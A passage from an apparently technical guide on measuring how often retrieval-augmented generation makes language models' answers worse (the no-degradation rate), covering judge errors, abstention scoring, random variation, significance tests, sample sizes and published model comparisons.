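Marking errors distort the NDR more than they distort the difference in average accuracy. If a judge wrongly rejects as many correct answers with retrieval as without it, the errors largely cancel when the evaluator subtracts one accuracy from the other. But in the NDR, a wrongly rejected answer with retrieval still counts as a loss whenever the closed-book answer was right.

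Error rates from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, show how much this can matter. Human raters found 72 percent of GPT-4o's answers correct. The LLM judge rejected 15 percent of those correct answers, some of them because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted about 3 percent of the incorrect ones. Suppose the same judge marked the 500-question example, and that its errors on the two answers to a question were independent:

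| Source of apparent losses | Real number | Number the judge would report |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right both ways | 0 | 37 |
| Questions lost | 25 | 21 |
| Questions wrong both ways | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 62 |

The NDR would fall from 95 percent to about 88, and the measured gain in accuracy would be 5.7 points instead of 7. The problem would be hard to notice from the averages alone.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a judge will usually give the same verdict when the model's answer is the same with and without retrieval. An evaluator can ensure this by reusing the first verdict. The false losses come mainly from answers that the model words differently after retrieval.

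A judge can also make more errors in one condition than in the other. Sok and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand, half on ordinary closed-book answers and half on answers that began with the first-token hint. The judge had wrongly rejected 4 of the ordinary answers and 9 of the hinted ones. Several of these rejected answers gave only a year, such as "1776" where the reference had the full date, July 4, 1776. In a retrieval study, a model that gave the full date closed-book and "1776" with retrieval would appear to have lost a correct answer. If the closed-book answer were "1776" and the answer with retrieval were wrong, the judge would mark both wrong and the study would miss a real loss.

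Human checking is therefore most useful on questions where the two verdicts differ. The 500-question example has 85 of these, 25 lost and 60 gained, which one person could check in an afternoon. The checker shouldn't know which answer came from retrieval. Checking only the apparent losses would be a mistake, because it removes false losses without finding any the judge missed, and so can only raise the NDR. Checking a random sample of the remaining questions gives a rough estimate of how many losses the judge missed.

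### Deciding how abstentions count

Models decline to answer at different rates with and without documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when models should decline, tested 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. On average, the models declined 9.4 percent of the answerable questions without documents and 2.7 percent with a single round of retrieval.

The usual scoring puts an abstention level with a wrong answer. An alternative is to rank it between a right answer and a wrong one. The choice affects which questions count as degraded:

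| Closed-book answer | Answer with retrieval | Abstention scored as wrong | Abstention scored above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Declined | Degraded | Degraded |
| Declined | Wrong | Not degraded | Degraded |
| Wrong | Declined | Not degraded | Not degraded |

The middle row matters most. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a drug's maximum dose, but gives a wrong dose when supplied with a near-miss document, has become more dangerous. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring doesn't capture this change.

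Papers that rank abstentions between right and wrong answers differ on how heavily to penalize errors. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus one. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a wrong answer loses four points. The size of the penalty changes a system's average score but not its NDR, because the NDR depends only on which of two answers scored higher.

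Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. Two of the commercial RAG systems in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* had overall accuracies of 96.8 and 86.6 percent, but they were almost equally accurate on the questions they answered, at 97.0 and 97.5 percent. The first system declined 0.2 percent of the questions, and the second declined 11.1 percent.

An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results, since either rule might favor the preferred system. The evaluator should also check the method for detecting abstentions. Fasolino searched for a fixed list of phrases that included "unclear" and "not provided", and such a list can misclassify a real answer that contains one of them.

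### Long answers and small drops

With ROUGE-2 recall, which Cao and colleagues use for WixQA's long answers, a very small change in wording can count as a degradation. The score is based on two-word sequences, and a 60-word reference answer contains 59 of them. If the closed-book answer reproduces all 59 and the answer with retrieval replaces one word in the middle with a synonym, two sequences no longer match and the score falls by 0.034. With a 15-word reference, the same change lowers the score by 0.143.

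A tolerance margin, written ε, allows for this. The answer with retrieval passes if:

f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0) − ε

With a margin of 0.05, a drop from 0.41 to 0.37 passes and a drop from 0.41 to 0.30 fails. To choose the margin, an evaluator could show people pairs of answers, without revealing which came from retrieval, and find how large a drop must be before they usually judge the lower-scoring answer to be worse. The evaluator could also base the margin on how much the score varies across repeated closed-book runs. The evaluator should set the margin before comparing models and also report the rate with no margin, because a generous margin could make a poor result look good.

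A margin can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Changing "refunds are available after 14 days" to "refunds are not available after 14 days" loses only one of the reference's two-word sequences. With a 60-word reference, that lowers the score by 0.017, half as much as the harmless synonym, so any margin wide enough to allow the synonym also allows the reversal. ROUGE-2 recall may also favor retrieval, because an answer that copies phrases from a help article will match a reference answer based on that article, while an equally correct closed-book answer in the model's own words will not.

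Judging answers fact by fact, as Cao and colleagues tried on 50 WixQA items, deals with these problems more directly. Rewording makes no difference to the score, and a drop means that the answer lost at least one fact. However, they compared only how the scores ranked models, and two scores could rank models identically but differ on which answers had become worse.

### What to report

Even on a single dataset, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes, results can change with the subset of questions, the document collection, the points at which engineers cut the passages and the scoring procedure. For another team to reproduce a no-degradation rate, the report of it has to state:

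- where the questions came from, how many there were, and whether anyone removed questions because models could answer them closed-book
- the document collection, its date, the date of the reference answers and the method of cutting passages
- the retriever, the retrieval size, the order of the passages and any reranker
- the exact model version, with its temperature, reasoning setting and length limit in each condition
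- both prompts in full
- the scoring rule and, for an LLM judge, its version, its prompt and its error rates against human marking, separately for closed-book answers and answers with retrieval
- how abstentions count, and how many there were in each condition
- the margin for a graded score, with the rate at a margin of zero alongside
- for right-or-wrong scoring, the number of questions right both ways, lost, gained and wrong both ways, and the number of runs behind those counts

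## Telling real degradation from random variation

A language model can answer a question correctly and then answer it wrongly when given the same prompt again. When this random variation occurs between a run without retrieved documents and a run with them, the evaluator records a lost answer that the documents did not cause. Cao and colleagues ran each setting only once because of the cost, so their rates include such losses.

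### Why the same prompt gives different answers

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but on hosted services it often doesn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include outputs that differ only in wording, so they don't measure how often a correct answer becomes wrong.

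The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips round much more finely, but the order of addition still matters. Drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order changes between runs because a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the chip groups its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was.

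Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation therefore mostly affects questions where the model gives different answers similar probabilities. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, points out that an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought, so reasoning models are more susceptible.

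In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) measured random variation in RAG by sending DeepSeek V4 Flash each prompt twice with the same retrieved documents, at the provider's default temperature. The two answers differed in meaning about 11 percent of the time on Natural Questions and about 3 percent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that was much easier for the model.

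Average accuracy can hide random changes in individual answers. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, ran a test of 1,540 questions six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs were only 13 questions apart. Many more than 13 answers may have changed, because losses and gains between runs mostly cancel in the total. On small test sets, the average itself varies more. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, scored nine system designs on 90 answerable questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. One of the more elaborate designs beat a simple one by 0.111 in the first run, trailed it by 0.022 in the second, and led by 0.033 in the third.

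An LLM judge adds its own variation because it can change its verdict on repeated calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

### How much degradation chance can produce

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, with or without documents, so retrieval has no effect. An answer is lost when the closed-book run is right and the run with retrieval is wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. The evaluator would report an NDR of 91 percent. Gains would also come to 9 percent, so average accuracy would stay the same.

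Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure. Suppose the model always answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, answers 20 percent correctly half the time, and never gets the other 20 percent right. Only the middle group can produce false losses:

0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 percent

This equals the degradation rate in the 500-question example, so chance could account for all 25 losses there. It could not easily account for the 60 gains, because chance alone produces as many gains as losses on average.

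The conditional loss rate has the same problem. In one closed-book run, the model above gets 70 percent of the questions right, and an evaluator might label these questions as known. In the next run, still without documents, it will miss 7.1 percent of the known questions, which is 5 percent of the full set. Random variation has little effect on the misleading rate of Zhou and colleagues, because a random error will seldom match the planted wrong answer, but a conditional loss rate on the same questions would count every random error.

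Requiring several correct answers before labeling a question as known makes random failures much less common. If the model must answer correctly in all three closed-book runs, the set of known questions shrinks from 70 to 62.5 percent of all questions, and the share of that set that fails in a fourth run falls from 7.1 to 2 percent.

Graded scores suffer most. If the score varies randomly and two answers never tie, the answer with retrieval has an even chance of scoring below the closed-book answer, so the NDR is 50 percent when retrieval has no effect. Cao and colleagues' strict test of retrieval size has an even lower baseline. With six retrieval sizes, the answer at the second size must score at least as well as one other answer, the answer at the third size must match or beat two others, and so on. Under pure chance, the average pass rate is:

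(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 5 = 29 percent

On a 50-question sample of WixQA, the long-answer dataset, Cao and colleagues' models scored about 47 percent on this test. That looks very poor compared with a perfect 100 percent, but less so compared with 29 percent. The researchers attribute part of the low robustness on WixQA to the variability of long answers.

### Rerunning the closed-book condition

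The simplest check is to run the closed-book condition a second time and count the questions that were right in the first run and wrong in the second. Their share of all questions is the rerun flip rate. A question with probability p of a right answer contributes p × (1 − p) on average, the same amount it would contribute to the degradation rate if retrieval had no effect. The evaluator can get a steadier estimate from the same two runs by also counting the questions that went from wrong to right and averaging the two counts.

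Both runs should go through the full procedure, including a fresh call to the judge if the main comparison uses one. Otherwise the rerun flip rate will leave out variation that the degradation rate includes.

If the degradation rate is 5 percent and the rerun flip rate is 4.5, the test offers little sign that the documents did harm. But subtracting one from the other doesn't give the true rate of harm, because retrieval can make some answers more reliable and others less so. Write p₀ for a question's probability of a right answer closed-book and p₁ for its probability with retrieval. On average, the difference between the two rates is:

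degradation rate − rerun flip rate = average of p₀ × (p₀ − p₁)

Questions that retrieval helps make a negative contribution, which can hide real losses. In this invented case, half of the questions become less reliable and half become more reliable:

| Questions | p₀ | p₁ | Rerun flip rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% | 45% |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 5% |
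| All | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17% | 25% |

Subtraction gives 8 points, but retrieval lowered the chance of a right answer by 40 points on half of the questions, an average loss of 20 points over the whole set.

Ning and Li used subtraction to study a related change, expanding a search index from one portion of a web collection to seven. On 400 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, answers from the small and large indexes differed in meaning 21.1 percent of the time. Repeated answers from the same index differed 10.9 percent of the time, leaving 10.25 points attributable to the expansion. Comparing the text of answers instead of their meaning would have been nearly useless without the subtraction, because 81.2 percent of answers differed between indexes and 74.8 percent differed within the same index.

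A rerun flip rate of zero can be misleading. A team that runs an open model on its own hardware may get identical closed-book answers every time, but adding documents changes the input, and any change of input can change the answer when two answers were almost equally likely. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, small changes to the prompts at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24 to 57 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 9 to 27 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's answers never change between reruns, a better control is a second closed-book run with a harmless rewording of the instructions.

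*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a more general reason not to rely on a low temperature. It separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On a test of code reasoning, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore made the answers more repeatable without making the comparison between models more precise.

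### Taking several samples per question

The rerun flip rate shows roughly how many losses chance could explain, but not which ones. To find out which questions retrieval makes the model answer worse, an evaluator has to ask each question several times with and without retrieval and compare how often the model answers correctly. A question that drops from 9 correct answers in 10 to 2 in 10 is much more worth investigating than one that drops from 6 to 5.

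The average fall in probability, counting rises as zero, then serves as a degradation rate that doesn't depend on a single draw. It is still biased upward when samples are few, because random rises don't cancel random falls. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the documents, the average apparent fall is 25 percentage points with one sample per condition, 12 with five and 6 with twenty. The evaluator can measure this bias by taking twice as many closed-book samples, splitting them into two equal groups and calculating the average fall from one group to the other.

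A stricter approach counts a loss only when the repeated answers all agree. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked language models to judge whether research ideas were novel, with and without the abstracts of five related papers. Each verdict was the majority of three calls. In one test, 22 of GPT-5.4's verdicts were correct without the abstracts and wrong with them. To exclude changes that might be chance, the researchers looked for causes only among ideas that the model had judged correctly in all three calls without the abstracts and wrongly in all three with them. They inspected ten of those.

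Simple probability shows what this rule achieves and what it costs. The table gives the chance of recording a loss under four rules, for two questions that retrieval doesn't affect and one that it harms badly:

| Rule for counting a loss | No effect, 50% chance of a right answer | No effect, 90% chance | Real fall from 90% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per condition | 25% | 9% | 63% |
| Majority of three | 25% | 2.7% | 76% |
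| Both of two runs agree | 6.3% | 0.8% | 40% |
| All three runs agree | 1.6% | 0.07% | 25% |

A majority vote does not help when the model is guessing, because the majority answer is then a guess too. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all the false losses, but it also misses three quarters of the real ones in the last column. It therefore works well for choosing cases to study, as Sternlicht and colleagues used it, but poorly for estimating how often retrieval does harm.

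Ning and Li applied a two-run version to the step from no retrieval to the smallest index. On Natural Questions, 33 of 400 questions had answers that agreed within each condition but differed between conditions, as did 3 of 200 on TriviaQA. These counts include every change of meaning, such as from one wrong answer to another or from "unknown" to a right answer, so the number of lost answers must be smaller.

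Repeated samples also make comparisons more precise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions, so averaging over several answers helps considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models' separate averages had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduced this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. Repeated samples can't show whether a different set of questions would give the same result, so an evaluator still needs more questions to test that.

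### Testing gains against losses

Once an evaluator has counts of lost and gained answers, the usual statistical test is McNemar's. It ignores questions whose outcome didn't change and asks whether the rest split evenly. If losses and gains are equally likely, the number of losses should behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With L losses and G gains, a quick version calculates:

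z = (G − L) / √(G + L)

By chance alone, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 less than 5 percent of the time. In the 500-question example, z is (60 − 25) / √85, or 3.8, so the improvement in accuracy is very unlikely to be luck.

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, give a real example with many more answers. They had two models answer 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using paragraphs the models had selected. They then let the models read up to two more paragraphs and answer again. Of the 6,000 answers, 211 changed from not matching the reference exactly to matching it, and 83 changed the other way. Accuracy rose from 54.0 to 56.2 percent, and McNemar's test gave a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion for a split at least that uneven.

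The result is strong evidence that extra reading helped more often than it hurt, but not that it was harmless. The test could have given an equally strong result with 1,000 losses, given enough gains to outweigh them. The test can also miss real degradation. With 100 losses and 100 gains, z is zero whether the changes are pure chance or the system reliably spoils 100 answers and reliably corrects 100 others.

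The 83 losses were 2.6 percent of the answers that had been right at first. But the models asked for more paragraphs on only 1,260 of those questions and kept the original answer on the rest. The loss rate among the 1,260 answers at risk was 6.6 percent.

Diehl and Lim also ran a control, but only for gains. They took 1,248 wrong answers for which a model had missed a necessary paragraph. Asking again with the same paragraphs corrected 17 of them, while adding the missing paragraphs corrected 335, so chance explains few of the corrections. The equivalent control for losses would be to repeat the questions the model originally answered correctly, with nothing added. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 83 losses the extra paragraphs caused.

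Comparing the conditions question by question also narrows the interval around the change in accuracy. For the 500-question example, the paired 95 percent interval runs from 3.4 to 10.6 points. An evaluator who had only the two averages and treated them as results from separate sets of questions would get 1.2 to 12.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever it is feasible.

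### How many questions are enough

The degradation rate needs an interval of its own. Wilson's formula works well for small percentages. For a rate d measured on n questions, the 95 percent interval is:

[ d + z²/2n ± z × √( d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 25 losses in 500 questions, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 3.4 to 7.3 percent. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions and in drawing one answer per condition. It doesn't separate losses the documents caused from losses that would have happened anyway, so a report should also give the rerun flip rate.

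If an evaluator finds no losses in 500 questions, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that, when no losses are found, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would lose about 6,000 answers a day.

Telling two systems apart takes more questions than most teams expect. Suppose that one has a true degradation rate of 5 percent and another 7 percent, and that the evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each system answers its own set of questions, each set needs:

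n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

With 500 questions each, the worse system's rate would have to be nearly 10 percent for the test to be that likely to detect the difference. Giving both systems the same questions helps if they tend to lose the same answers. When both lose the same answer on 3 percent of the questions, about 1,200 questions are enough. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing model evaluations, includes calculations of this kind and can simulate cases where shared difficulty correlates the results.

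Testing more retrieval settings doesn't substitute for testing more questions, because comparisons that share a question aren't independent. If an evaluator tests 500 questions in 36 settings, all 36 comparisons for a question use the same closed-book answer. Most of the documents overlap too, since the top 10 passages include the top 5, and reversing their order adds no new ones. Treating the 18,000 comparisons as independent would make the interval around a 5 percent rate too narrow, at 4.7 to 5.3 percent.

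The standard correction divides the number of comparisons by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With 36 comparisons and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 18.5, so the 18,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 970 independent ones. The interval is then roughly 3.6 to 6.4 percent.

Evaluators can account for the correlation between answers to the same question without guessing its size. Ning and Li used a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result thousands of times. They kept all of a question's answers together in each draw, so the spread of the results reflected the number of questions rather than the number of answers. Miller's clustered standard errors serve the same purpose and can also group related questions, such as several about the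 same passage. The same caution applies to Diehl and Lim's 6,000 answers, because two models answered the same 3,000 questions. In the worst case, where the two models' changes always coincided, z would fall from 7.5 to 5.3, still far beyond what chance would produce.

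## How models compare on the no-degradation rate

Cao and colleagues have published two rounds of results, one on models from 2024 and early 2025 and one on newer models. In both rounds, most answers with retrieval scored at least as well as the closed-book answers. The results are less useful for choosing between models, because each model's NDR appears only as a bar in a chart.

### Models from 2024 and early 2025

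The first version covered eleven models. Four were from Meta's Llama family, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other open models were Mistral Nemo (12 billion), Mistral Large (123 billion), and Cohere's Command R and Command R+ (32 and 104 billion). The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All eleven models scored above 80 percent on the NDR and on the two companion measures, retrieval size robustness and retrieval order robustness. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90. Cao and colleagues were surprised that the scores were so high, because earlier studies with artificially misleading documents had found models easy to distract. But 80 percent isn't a demanding standard, because a model that answers half of the questions correctly closed-book can have an NDR of 80 percent and still lose two in five of those correct answers when given retrieved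 documents.

The models differed much more in accuracy than in robustness (the geometric mean of the three measures). On a chart of the two, the accuracy axis runs from 30 to 70 percent and the robustness axis only from 84 to 92. Small gaps in robustness may not be real. With 1,500 questions and a degradation rate near 10 percent, the 95 percent interval around a model's NDR could be as wide as 1.5 points either way. Marking errors add to the uncertainty. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of 2,000 answers.

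Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate with retrieval as GPT-4o and o3-mini but less robust, and Cao and colleagues concluded that the OpenAI models were the better choice in practice. That choice makes sense for a product whose users need consistent answers, but a less robust model with the same accuracy may also correct more wrong answers.

Most models became more accurate as the number of documents grew, and Cao and colleagues suggested adding documents up to the input limit if the budget allows. The averages again hid losses, because each increase spoiled some answers while correcting others. Some models received fewer than 100 documents in the "100 documents" setting, because the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones when the full set exceeded a model's input limit.

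Document order made little difference to average accuracy, but the best order varied by model. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the retriever's ranking. All the others did better with the ranking reversed, which puts the top passage next to the question. A comparison that uses only one order therefore favors some models over others.

Retrieval lowered average accuracy in a few cases, namely for Command R+ on Natural Questions, and for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA with passages from the embedding retriever.

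### Why larger models can have lower rates

Larger models were generally more accurate but not more robust. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a higher combined robustness score than Llama 3.1 70B. Cao and colleagues attributed this reversal mainly to the NDR. Larger models answer more questions correctly closed-book, so there are more right answers that retrieved documents can turn into wrong ones.

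This explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one that fits. Suppose retrieval makes the 8B model lose its right answer on 8 percent of all questions and the 70B model on 12 percent. If they answer 40 and 60 percent correctly closed-book, each loses 20 percent of its right answers, and the larger model loses more only because it has more of them. If the 8B model instead answers 50 percent correctly, it loses only 16 percent of its right answers, so the larger model is easier to mislead. The first version doesn't give conditional loss rates, so readers can't tell which case applies.

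Either way, Cao and colleagues recommend extra caution when adding retrieval to a model that already answers questions on the subject well.

### Mistral Large and the value of a perfect rate

Models can change rank when retrieval makes some of their answers worse. Mistral Large was more accurate than o3-mini closed-book, but with retrieval it fell behind o3-mini and below its own closed-book accuracy. Cao and colleagues report that it failed to preserve its closed-book performance on about 14 percent of the samples. If it had always kept the better of its closed-book and retrieval answers, it would have beaten o3-mini with retrieval too.

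The accuracy axis of the chart for this comparison runs from about 60 to 80 percent. If Mistral Large's closed-book accuracy was in that range, its losses on 14 percent of all samples equal between 17 and 23 percent of the samples it answered correctly without retrieved documents.

According to the caption of the same chart, better robustness could add 12 points for both models. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the gain from a perfect NDR equals the degradation rate, so a rate of 14 percent should mean a gain of 14 points. Partial credit might explain the difference for Mistral Large. On ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous questions, the judge checked separately whether an answer covered each reading. An answer that drops from covering two readings to one has become worse, but it loses only half its score under partial credit.

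The 12-point gain is harder to explain for o3-mini. If its NDR was above 90 percent, retrieval made its answers worse less than 10 percent of the time, so perfect robustness would add less than 10 points on average. The caption might describe the gain at one retrieval size, or the 90 percent might be the combined score rather than the NDR.

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues write that retrieval improved the open models' accuracy in every case except Command R+ on Natural Questions. This claim conflicts with the result for Mistral Large unless it refers to each model's best retrieval size. The example still shows that lost answers can reverse a ranking, but the figures 12 and 14 are best treated as approximate.

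### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5

The current version covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Every measure is above 75 percent, compared with above 80 percent in the first version. Cao and colleagues also changed the datasets, the prompts and the judges, so the lower figure doesn't mean that newer models are less robust.

Robustness is much lower on WixQA, whose customer-support questions need long answers. Part of that drop comes from the graded scoring, which counts even a trivial fall in score as a degradation. One dataset like this can lower a model's average considerably. A model with an NDR of 95 percent on four short-answer datasets and 55 percent on a fifth dataset would average 87 percent, which is lower than its NDR on the first four and much higher than its NDR on the fifth.

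No model is best on every dataset. GPT-5 is usually the most robust on short answers, but the smaller GPT-5-mini beats it on MS MARCO, the set of Bing queries. GPT-5-mini may score higher there because it has fewer right answers to lose, or the difference may be chance. The five datasets average about 380 questions each. With that many questions and a degradation rate of 10 percent, the margin of error for one model's NDR can be as large as 3 points either way.

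The paper's advice to developers has changed more than its scores. In the first version, Cao and colleagues wrote that developers could "safely apply RAG without overly stressing" about whether it would beat closed-book answers or about the number and order of documents, though they warned that the remaining failures could matter in high-stakes uses. They now recommend deciding case by case. This also fits their original results better, because retrieval had lowered average accuracy for some combinations of model and dataset.

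### Showing the model its own answer

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt could prevent losses. In their OwnKnow method, the model first answers closed-book, and the researchers then add that answer to the RAG prompt with the documents, labeled as the model's previous answer. In the first version, this was the only prompting method that consistently made models more robust.

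The likely reason is that the earlier answer anchors the model. A model that has already answered "St. Louis" is less likely to switch to "Chicago" because of one passage. But a wrong earlier answer also makes the model less likely to switch. Cao and colleagues found that OwnKnow could lower a model's best accuracy across retrieval sizes. In the 500-question example, suppose OwnKnow cut the lost answers from 25 to 12 and the gained answers from 60 to 40. The NDR would rise from 95 to 97.6 percent, while accuracy with retrieval would fall from 70 to 68.6 percent.

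OwnKnow can also raise the NDR without making the model better at handling documents. It puts the model's closed-book answer in the prompt, and that same answer serves as the baseline. By copying it, the model avoids the random variation that could turn a right answer wrong if it answered afresh. An evaluator could measure this effect by rerunning the closed-book condition with and without the earlier answer in the prompt and comparing how many right answers change.

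Another method, S2A, has the model pick out the relevant documents and then answer from those alone. It had worked in earlier tests with artificial distractions, but it didn't make models more robust here. Cao and colleagues suspect that real search results are harder to filter. Near misses could well be the reason. A passage about Chicago's selection as host of the 1904 Olympics looks relevant, so a model that it can mislead may also keep it.

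### Reasoning and search tools

The current version includes a condition with reasoning switched off. The effect of switching it off on the NDR is hard to interpret without closed-book accuracy, because reasoning can help a model answer with or without documents. Suppose a model with reasoning answers 350 of 500 questions correctly closed-book and loses 28 of them with retrieval. Without reasoning, it answers 250 correctly and loses 25. Switching reasoning off raises the NDR from 94.4 to 95 percent, even though the model loses 10 percent of its correct closed-book answers instead of 8.

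In another condition, the model gets the documents from a search tool instead of in the user's message. Many current products work this way. The developer describes a search function to the model, the model issues a query, and the software returns the documents in a separate part of the conversation. The model has to use the tool in this condition, so comparing it with the ordinary prompt mainly measures the effect of how the documents arrive.

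When Cao and colleagues made the tool optional, GPT-5 used it 33 percent of the time and Qwen-4B, a small open model, used it 87 percent of the time. The Claude and Gemini models used it more than 99 percent of the time.

These rates affect the NDR. When a model doesn't search, it gives another closed-book answer, which can be worse than the first only because of random variation or the different prompt. If documents would make 6 percent of a model's answers worse when it searched for every question, they would make only 2 percent worse when it searched for a random third of the questions, but they would also improve only a third as many answers. A model can therefore improve its NDR just by searching less. With optional search, the NDR measures both how well a model decides when to search and how well it uses what it finds, though the decision about when to search hardly matters for Claude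 and Gemini.

Whether GPT-5's 33 percent is a good rate depends on which questions it searched for. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested this by sorting questions by whether models could answer them from their own knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90 to 92 percent of the questions beyond their knowledge and for only 2 of the 200 they could answer. With search, both models reached 83 percent accuracy on the questions they couldn't answer without it.

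That is close to ideal behavior, but the test made it fairly easy to decide whether to search. Closed-book accuracy was at least 98.5 percent on the familiar questions, so there were few borderline cases. A model gets many ordinary questions right only some of the time, and a decision not to search is most likely to be wrong on those questions.

### How much accuracy perfect robustness could add

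Cao and colleagues estimate that perfect robustness would raise accuracy by 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Qwen-4B. They calculate this by taking the best answer the model has produced so far across retrieval sizes and document orders. This is an upper limit, because choosing the best of many answers also counts some that were correct by chance.

To see how much luck can add, take the earlier example of a model that always gets 60 percent of the questions right and gets another 20 percent right half the time. Assume that changing the size or order of the documents has no effect on its chances, and that each answer is an independent attempt:

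| Answers to choose from | Accuracy when the best one counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 77.5% |
| 6 | 79.7% |
| 18 | 80% |

Six retrieval sizes and three orders give 18 answers with each retriever. In this example, choosing the best of them adds 10 points even though the model is already perfectly robust to changes in its documents. Questions that a model almost never gets right can add even more. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the 18 is right is 85 percent.

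The sets of documents overlap, so real answers aren't independent, and luck will usually add less than these figures. Luck could still account for much of GPT-5's 8-point gain. It may also explain part of the difference between the two models, because a small model is probably unsure about more questions.

An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the model exactly the same documents 18 times and choosing the best answer in the same way. If that added 5 points for GPT-5, changes in document size and order would explain no more than about 3 of the 8 points. Even those 3 points would be hard to obtain in a working product, because the researchers identified the best output using reference answers, which a product doesn't have.

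The 12 points in the first version came from a different calculation, in which the only options were the closed-book answer and an answer with retrieval. Comparing that figure with the newer 8 and 15 points therefore can't show whether models have improved.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published an NDR for a model released in 2026. Three papers from October 2026 give related figures.

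*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) compares closed-book answers with answers based on retrieved literature for 250 questions about fusion research. Retrieval raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and to 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 didn't improve significantly. Without a no-degradation rate, readers can't tell whether retrieval changed few of GPT-5.4's answers or improved many and worsened about as many.

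For Claude Opus 4.6, the results of Yang and colleagues make it possible to calculate limits on the NDR. They tested it and several older models on 700 multiple-choice questions, with five retrieved passages per question. The same arithmetic as in the 500-question example turns the published accuracies into these ranges:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | NDR, correct documents | NDR, mixed documents | NDR, false documents |
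|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7–100% | 95.0–100% | 74.7–96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4–100% | 82.4–95.7% | 52.2–65.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9–100% | 91.3–100% | 50.4–73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100% | 81.6–98.5% | 29.9–46.8% |

The mixed collection contained twelve corrupted documents for every correct one, and about 79 percent of the passages the models received were corrupted. In the last column, every document supported a wrong answer. The ranges don't include sampling error, which is up to 3.7 points either way for each accuracy figure.

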